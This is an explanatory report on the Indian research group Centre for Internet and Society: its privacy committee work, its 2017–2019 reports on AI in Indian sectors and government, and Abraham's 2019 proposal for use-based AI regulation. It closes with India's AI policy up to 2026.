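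As far as the published documents show, Abraham's part was to comment in the press. He told Mishra that India's negotiators deserved applause for "exporting Indian best practice to global copyright policy". This is only partly convincing, because campaigners had been pressing for the treaty for three years before India had a copyright exception for disabled people. The treaty is also narrower than Indian law, as Abraham himself pointed out. India's exception covers every disability and every kind of work, whereas the treaty is for people who cannot read print and applies mostly to books.

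The Centre also sent speakers to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting where governments, companies and campaigners discuss the internet but make no binding rules. Prakash attended in Vilnius in 2010. Staff spoke on twelve panels in Baku in 2012 and on seven in Bali in 2013, where Abraham, Prakash and the legal researcher Chinmayi Arun took part. These invitations to speak are evidence that other participants wanted to hear from the Centre, but not that any government changed its policy as a result.

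### Privacy

The Centre came closer to writing government policy on privacy than on any other subject. In December 2011 India had no general privacy law, although the state was building Aadhaar and other large databases. The Planning Commission's *Constitution of Group of experts to deliberate on Privacy issues* (2011) set up a group under A.P. Shah, a former chief justice of the Delhi High Court, to study other countries' privacy laws, examine how government programmes affected privacy, and suggest what a privacy bill should contain.

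Prakash was the Centre's representative among the twelve members. The others included the head of the agency that ran Aadhaar, the president of NASSCOM, the television journalist Barkha Dutt, the legal researcher Usha Ramanathan, and Gulshan Rai, the official drawn into the dispute over Google.

The group met seven times and reported in October 2012, more than six months late. The Centre's *Q&A to the Report of the Group of Experts on Privacy* (Hickok, 2012) set out the group's recommendations. A single law would require government departments and companies to follow nine principles. Organisations would have to tell people what data they were collecting and why, and people could withdraw their consent at any time and see and correct their records. One national and four regional privacy commissioners would enforce the law, with power to investigate and to fine, but only a court could award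 compensation.

The group proposed co-regulation for companies. An industry body could write privacy rules for its own sector and submit them to the commissioner. If the commissioner approved, the industry body would enforce the rules, but the commissioner could still punish a company that broke them. Companies in sectors without their own rules would follow the nine national principles.

This design suits the light regulation that Abraham favoured, and he had called for a privacy commissioner with similar powers in a column two months before. But the group also included the president of NASSCOM and the head of the Data Security Council of India, who had at least as much reason to want industry to write its own rules. The published record does not show which parts came from Prakash or from any other member.

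The hardest argument was over intelligence agencies and the police. Governments could depart from the principles for national security, public order and the investigation of crime, among other reasons. Hickok stressed that these were not blanket exceptions, because each use had to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. But according to DNA's newspaper report, *Experts committee moots law to protect privacy*, several unnamed members had tried and failed to bring the intelligence agencies that tap phones and intercept emails under the proposed law.

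For the Shah report, Prakash held the committee seat and Hickok explained the outcome to the public. Abraham ran the organisation that employed them and praised the report in Forbes India. Sen gave him too much credit by presenting the report as the best example of results from his own efforts. Abraham's own committee work was on the DNA Profiling Bill. The Centre had prepared for that work with public meetings in 2012 and 2013, one of which brought in critics of DNA databases from Britain and the United States.

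The Centre drafted its own Privacy (Protection) Bill in 2013, without waiting for the government to turn the Shah report into law, and revised it after workshops in several large cities. In March 2014 it asked the public to comment on a new version by Bhairav Acharya, who had worked for the Centre as a consultant. Officials can borrow text from a complete bill, and writing one forces the drafters to settle details that a list of principles leaves open. There is little sign that the bill made the government act sooner, and Parliament did not pass a general data protection law until 2023.

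## What did the Centre say about artificial intelligence in India between 2017 and 2019?

The Centre came to artificial intelligence through big data, the very large collections of records that governments and companies search for patterns. In May 2016 it published Hickok, Chattapadhyay and Abraham's *Big Data in Governance in India* (2016), five case studies funded by the MacArthur Foundation. They covered predictive policing (the use of past records to estimate where crimes will happen), Aadhaar, credit scoring, smart electricity meters and public transport data. The contributors accepted that such systems could make the state more efficient, but warned of institutional bias in police software and of lenders using data on people's behaviour to exclude them from credit.

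Abraham co-edited these studies, but his name is not on any of the sector reports on AI that followed.

### The sector reports

In December 2017 the Centre published a review of the literature on AI. By September 2018 it had added four draft reports, funded by Google India, on health care, finance, manufacturing and governance. Elonnai Hickok co-wrote all four. Amber Sinha, who later succeeded Abraham, co-wrote three and helped edit the fourth.

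Each report asked the same four questions, which the Centre for Internet and Society labelled use, actors, impact and regulation:

- What does the sector use AI for now, and how do people there talk about it?
- Who develops it, puts it to work and regulates it?
- What effects has it had, and what effects could it have?
- What makes it hard to write policy for?

The Centre's researchers found that Indian start-ups often built prototypes on American or European data because India had few good open datasets, and then had to retrain their systems for Indian users. Health start-ups told them that doctors and hospitals asked for proof of a clinical trial, but that trials were expensive and could take so long that the product was obsolete by the end.

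*Artificial Intelligence in the Governance Sector in India* (Basu and Hickok, 2018) is the report most relevant to the Centre's later arguments. It covers policing, education, defence, the courts and other government functions. Basu and Hickok distinguished AI from automation with the rule of thumb that AI replaces the brain and automation replaces the muscles. They relied mostly on press releases, media briefings and newspaper articles, and discussed the work with outsiders at a roundtable in March 2018 and a conference session in June.

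The Centre concluded that most uses of AI in Indian government were still "on the horizon". A company in Hyderabad had built a police robot, for example, but nobody had deployed it. The National Informatics Centre was only piloting a system to judge the condition of toilets built under a national sanitation programme. The Centre for Internet and Society relied on American examples when discussing AI in the courts.

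A few systems were already running. Delhi's police worked with the Indian space agency on software that combined emergency calls with satellite images to find crime hotspots. Police in Punjab had an app that compared a photograph of a suspect with stored pictures and returned the person's criminal record.

Private firms supplied most of the technology. The start-up Staqu worked on the Punjab app and a similar one in Rajasthan. Microsoft worked with Andhra Pradesh to predict which children would drop out of school, and with Karnataka to forecast crop prices. Innefu tracked social media posts for two national security forces to forecast where protests would break out. The main exception was defence, where government laboratories built many of the robots and drones.

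Basu and Hickok saw an advantage in India's slow start because the country could learn from mistakes in America, Britain and China before buying the same tools. They wanted regulators to choose from a "regulatory spectrum" according to the effects of each use, rather than apply a single approach. Abraham based his own brief on this idea a year later.

The conclusion that little AI was in use is probably right, but the evidence for individual projects is weak. Several of the Microsoft examples rely on Microsoft's own web pages. In a report dated September 2018, the researchers also repeated a forecast that five states would have predictive policing by March 2018, without checking whether it had come true. Some of their examples don't meet their own test, such as a bomb-disposal robot that a soldier steers by remote control. If anything, these weaknesses mean that even less AI was in use than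 the report suggests.

### The response to NITI Aayog

In June 2018 NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a 115-page discussion paper on a national AI strategy. It did not ask for public comments, but Abraham, Hickok and seven colleagues at the Centre responded, with Abraham as the first-named author. Their response, *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, called the strategy a welcome step but listed problems with it.

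NITI Aayog had chosen to concentrate on health care, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport. The Centre thought NITI Aayog should also have included manufacturing, where AI affects safety and jobs, and services, where it affects consumers' privacy. The Centre was worried that defence was missing, because India was chairing an international group of experts on autonomous weapons that year. It was also surprised to find nothing on access for disabled people, which a government task force had covered in an AI report a few months earlier.

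The Centre objected most strongly to the plans for smart cities. NITI Aayog had suggested using advanced surveillance systems and software that monitored people's social media activity to keep the public safe. The Centre said this conflicted with due process and with the principle that the police need reasonable grounds to suspect someone. It also rejected the description of India as an "ideal test-bed" for AI that other developing countries might later use. India had no comprehensive privacy law at the time, so Indians would be test subjects for technologies with unknown effects.

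Many of the Centre's demands on AI came from its older programmes. For ten years its staff had argued that the government should not depend on technology that only the supplier controls. They now wanted the public to be able to audit the AI that government uses, especially where it affects fundamental rights, even if the code was not free software. They wanted publicly funded AI research to follow the principles of free software, open standards and open data, and warned that widespread patents on algorithms could shut out small companies. For private systems, they pointed to the right under Indian copyright law to reverse-engineer software, or take a program apart to learn how it works.

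The model for regulation came from the privacy work. Abraham and colleagues thought self-regulation would not be enough, because India lacked strong industry bodies to enforce it. They recommended co-regulation, citing the Shah group's report. They also criticised NITI Aayog for ignoring two newer ideas in data protection, a right to an explanation of an automated decision and a right to opt out of such decisions.

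Two of the paper's demands, both about safety, had less to do with the Centre's earlier work. The paper called for a compulsory kill switch, a control that shuts a machine down, in all "kinetic" AI, meaning AI that acts physically, such as a robot or a driverless car. It also called for a human in the loop, so that a system cannot act until a person tells it to, wherever there were significant risks to safety or human rights. A kill switch is a weak safeguard by itself, since a car that stops dead on a motorway can cause an accident. The paper did not discuss how a machine should stop safely.

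### Other work by colleagues in 2018

The task force whose report had covered disability belonged to the commerce ministry. Hickok, Mohandas and Barooah (2018), in *The AI Task Force Report*, pointed out that only two of its 18 members were women and that civil society was not represented. They criticised the task force for treating Aadhaar as a foundation for AI while the Supreme Court was still deciding whether Aadhaar was constitutional. They also thought the task force should have held the government to a higher standard than companies, because the state has more power over citizens and a duty to protect their rights.

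In September, Sinha, Hickok and Basu (2018) turned the year's research into a policy agenda in *AI in India*. They asked for a general privacy law, a review of each sector's existing rules before anyone wrote new ones, and a central agency to coordinate the sector regulators. They also suggested regulating a system more strictly if it tries to predict human behaviour, if its mistakes could do serious harm, or if its main users are agents of the state. By these tests, software that police use to decide whom to watch needs much stricter rules than software that sends farmers weather alerts.

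By then the Centre had joined the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies and civil society groups. It had also contributed to an initiative by the IEEE, an international engineers' association, on the ethics of autonomous systems. Membership gave the Centre a place in international discussions but is not evidence that the Centre influenced them.

### Abraham's 2019 brief

Abraham set out his own view in his September 2019 policy brief. The Centre for Internet and Society launched it in Delhi with the Centre for Communication Governance, a research group at the city's National Law University. Three of the Centre's programme officers and four interns helped with the research. The brief's web page carries the usual disclaimer that the views are the author's own.

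Abraham's *Artificial Intelligence: a Full-Spectrum Regulatory Challenge* began with two views he thought mistaken. Some companies wanted people to believe that no existing law applied to AI. Some campaigners saw AI as a trick that companies use to escape regulation, and so demanded heavy rules for companies. Abraham replied that some corporate uses are harmless, while some government uses are among the worst violations of human rights.

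He therefore proposed to choose the rules for each use by asking who is using the AI, whom it affects, and which of their rights are at stake. The possible answers run from absolute forbearance to absolute prohibition. Data protection law would apply throughout. These are his main proposals, in the order of his text:

| Use of AI | Proposed rules |
|---|---|
| Centralised mass surveillance by the state | Absolute prohibition |
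| Other police work | A human in the loop; internal audits of code and data; consistent results; explanations that an officer can check |
| Welfare and other public services | An official who can override the system; free software, open standards and open training data |
| Education, credit, housing, health and employment | A person who can override the system; discrimination law; privacy assessments; self-certification; investigation if the regulator strongly suspects discrimination; strict liability |
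| Goods such as robots and drones | Kill switches; safety standards; licensing; strict liability; rights to reverse-engineer and repair |
| Social media, marketplaces, search engines and advice services | Controls that let users change what they see; consumer and competition law; co-regulation |
| Content services such as Netflix | Self-regulation |
| Research | Ethics review |

Facial recognition shows how the method works. If the police want to run it across a city's cameras, the users are police who can arrest people, the system affects everyone who walks past, and the rights at stake include liberty and privacy. Abraham would ban it because he thought it unrealistic to give the police, the army or the intelligence agencies such a powerful tool and expect them to obey strict conditions on its use.

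A university team that studies the same technology has no power to arrest anyone, so Abraham would let it work under an ethics board. The board would approve the project at the start and again every year, and would publish its decisions. He wanted these boards to be stricter than they were. They often ignored AI research because it used public or anonymous data, but someone who combines several such datasets may be able to identify the people in them. (His source for the gap in the rules was an American government notice, so it is weak evidence about Indian universities.)

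For welfare programmes, Abraham wanted citizens to be able to blame a particular official when a system wrongly refused them benefits. He asked only for a human *on* the loop, meaning that the system acts by itself but a person watches and can overrule it. Having a person approve every decision would take too long in a programme that serves millions.

He also wanted to fix the government's free software policies. Ordinary free software licences require a supplier to share its code when it hands over a program, but not when it runs the program on its own servers. Abraham proposed the GNU Affero General Public License, which covers software that people use over a network.

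Abraham would have let companies keep their code and data secret, because he accepted that trade secrets help them compete. But they would have to keep detailed logs, like an aircraft's black box, and would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had not been careless. For social media, he proposed letting users see and change what an algorithm is designed to maximise. He also wanted competition law to make large platforms share data and content with rival services. Such sharing would have hurt Facebook, a funder of the brief and later his employer, so it is hard to read this proposal as a favour to the company.

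Abraham called the brief a "straw man" for others to improve. It is clearly unfinished, ending with the heading "Individuals" and no text beneath it, and in August 2020 the Centre's website still labelled it a working draft. He left out military use because he lacked the expertise, although he used a weapon's "kill shot" to explain human control in the section on policing. He gave no worked example of absolute forbearance, which leaves that end of his scale much less clear than the other.

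The brief is less demanding in two ways than the response he had signed the year before. In 2018 he and his colleagues wanted a human in the loop wherever there were significant risks to rights, but in 2019 he kept this rule only for the police. They had also wanted the public to be able to audit government AI, especially where it affected fundamental rights, but in 2019 he exempted the police, citing security and possible misuse. A welfare office would therefore have to publish its code, while a police force, which can do more harm, would not.

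### Does the argument hold up?

Abraham contrasted his method with ethics codes, a single general law, and uniform principles or human rights standards. He thought each would regulate some uses too much and others too little.

Abraham is most convincing about ethics codes. A company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive, and he valued such codes only where companies used them to go beyond the legal minimum. Some later experts shared his doubts. Mohanty and Sahu (2024) interviewed 17 officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars for *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie India. One interviewee said self-regulation did little to separate good companies from bad ones. Others defended it, saying that companies have commercial reasons to comply, such as winning contracts, and that it had worked in Indian digital advertising.

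The case against a general law is weaker. Mohanty and Sahu found broad agreement that India did not need a comprehensive AI law for the time being, and one scholar told them that such a law might lack nuance. But a general law can set different rules for different uses. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sorts systems into four levels of risk and sets different duties for each. Abraham's own scheme also depends on a general data protection law, which India did not have in 2019.

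A general law would also help with uses that fit two of his categories. For example, a company selling a chatbot that gives medical advice would face strict liability as a health service but co-regulation as an advice service, and Abraham did not explain which rules would apply. The problem is worse for today's large AI models, because one model can serve a hospital, a bank and a police force at once. Abraham excluded the development of AI from the brief, so it contains almost nothing about the duties of the company that builds the model. Microsoft has since asked for laws aimed at the most capable models themselves, according to Mohanty and Sahu.

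His objection to human rights standards is partly about wording, since his own three tests include the rights at stake. He opposed applying the same rule to everyone. But courts that apply human rights law already consider whether a restriction is proportionate, so uniform principles can still produce different results for a police force and a film website.

The most serious practical objection is that detailed rules need capable regulators. Abraham and his colleagues themselves mentioned India's "limited regulatory budget" in 2018. Under the brief, officials would have to enforce discrimination law in five sectors, approve codes of conduct for platforms, license drones and watch for algorithms that collude on prices. Mohanty and Sahu give reasons to doubt the brief's proposal for co-regulation. They found that co-regulation had failed elsewhere in India because the government would not give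 up authority and the industry bodies had conflicts of interest and too little financial independence. They advised against using it for AI until it had worked in other fields.

Parts of the brief meet this objection. A ban on mass surveillance is easier to check than a long list of conditions, and Abraham chose strict liability for goods partly because it was the simplest rule to enforce. Self-certification also lets regulators investigate only suspicious cases. The bans and liability rules could therefore work with a weak regulator, but the plans for platforms probably could not.

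### India's policy since then

India first took a course closer to the uniform principles that Abraham had rejected. The government's 2025 AI governance guidelines, which IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) described as principle-based, came without a new statute. In February 2026 the government added a narrower rule, closer to Abraham's approach, that requires platforms to remove AI-generated content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it. By July the ministry's top official thought the time had "probably" come for separate legislation, The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reported. In October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, went further and said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). He had promised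 a consultation paper within a month, but on 6 December the Hindustan Times reported that it was late and that the ministry had cited developments in advanced AI models.
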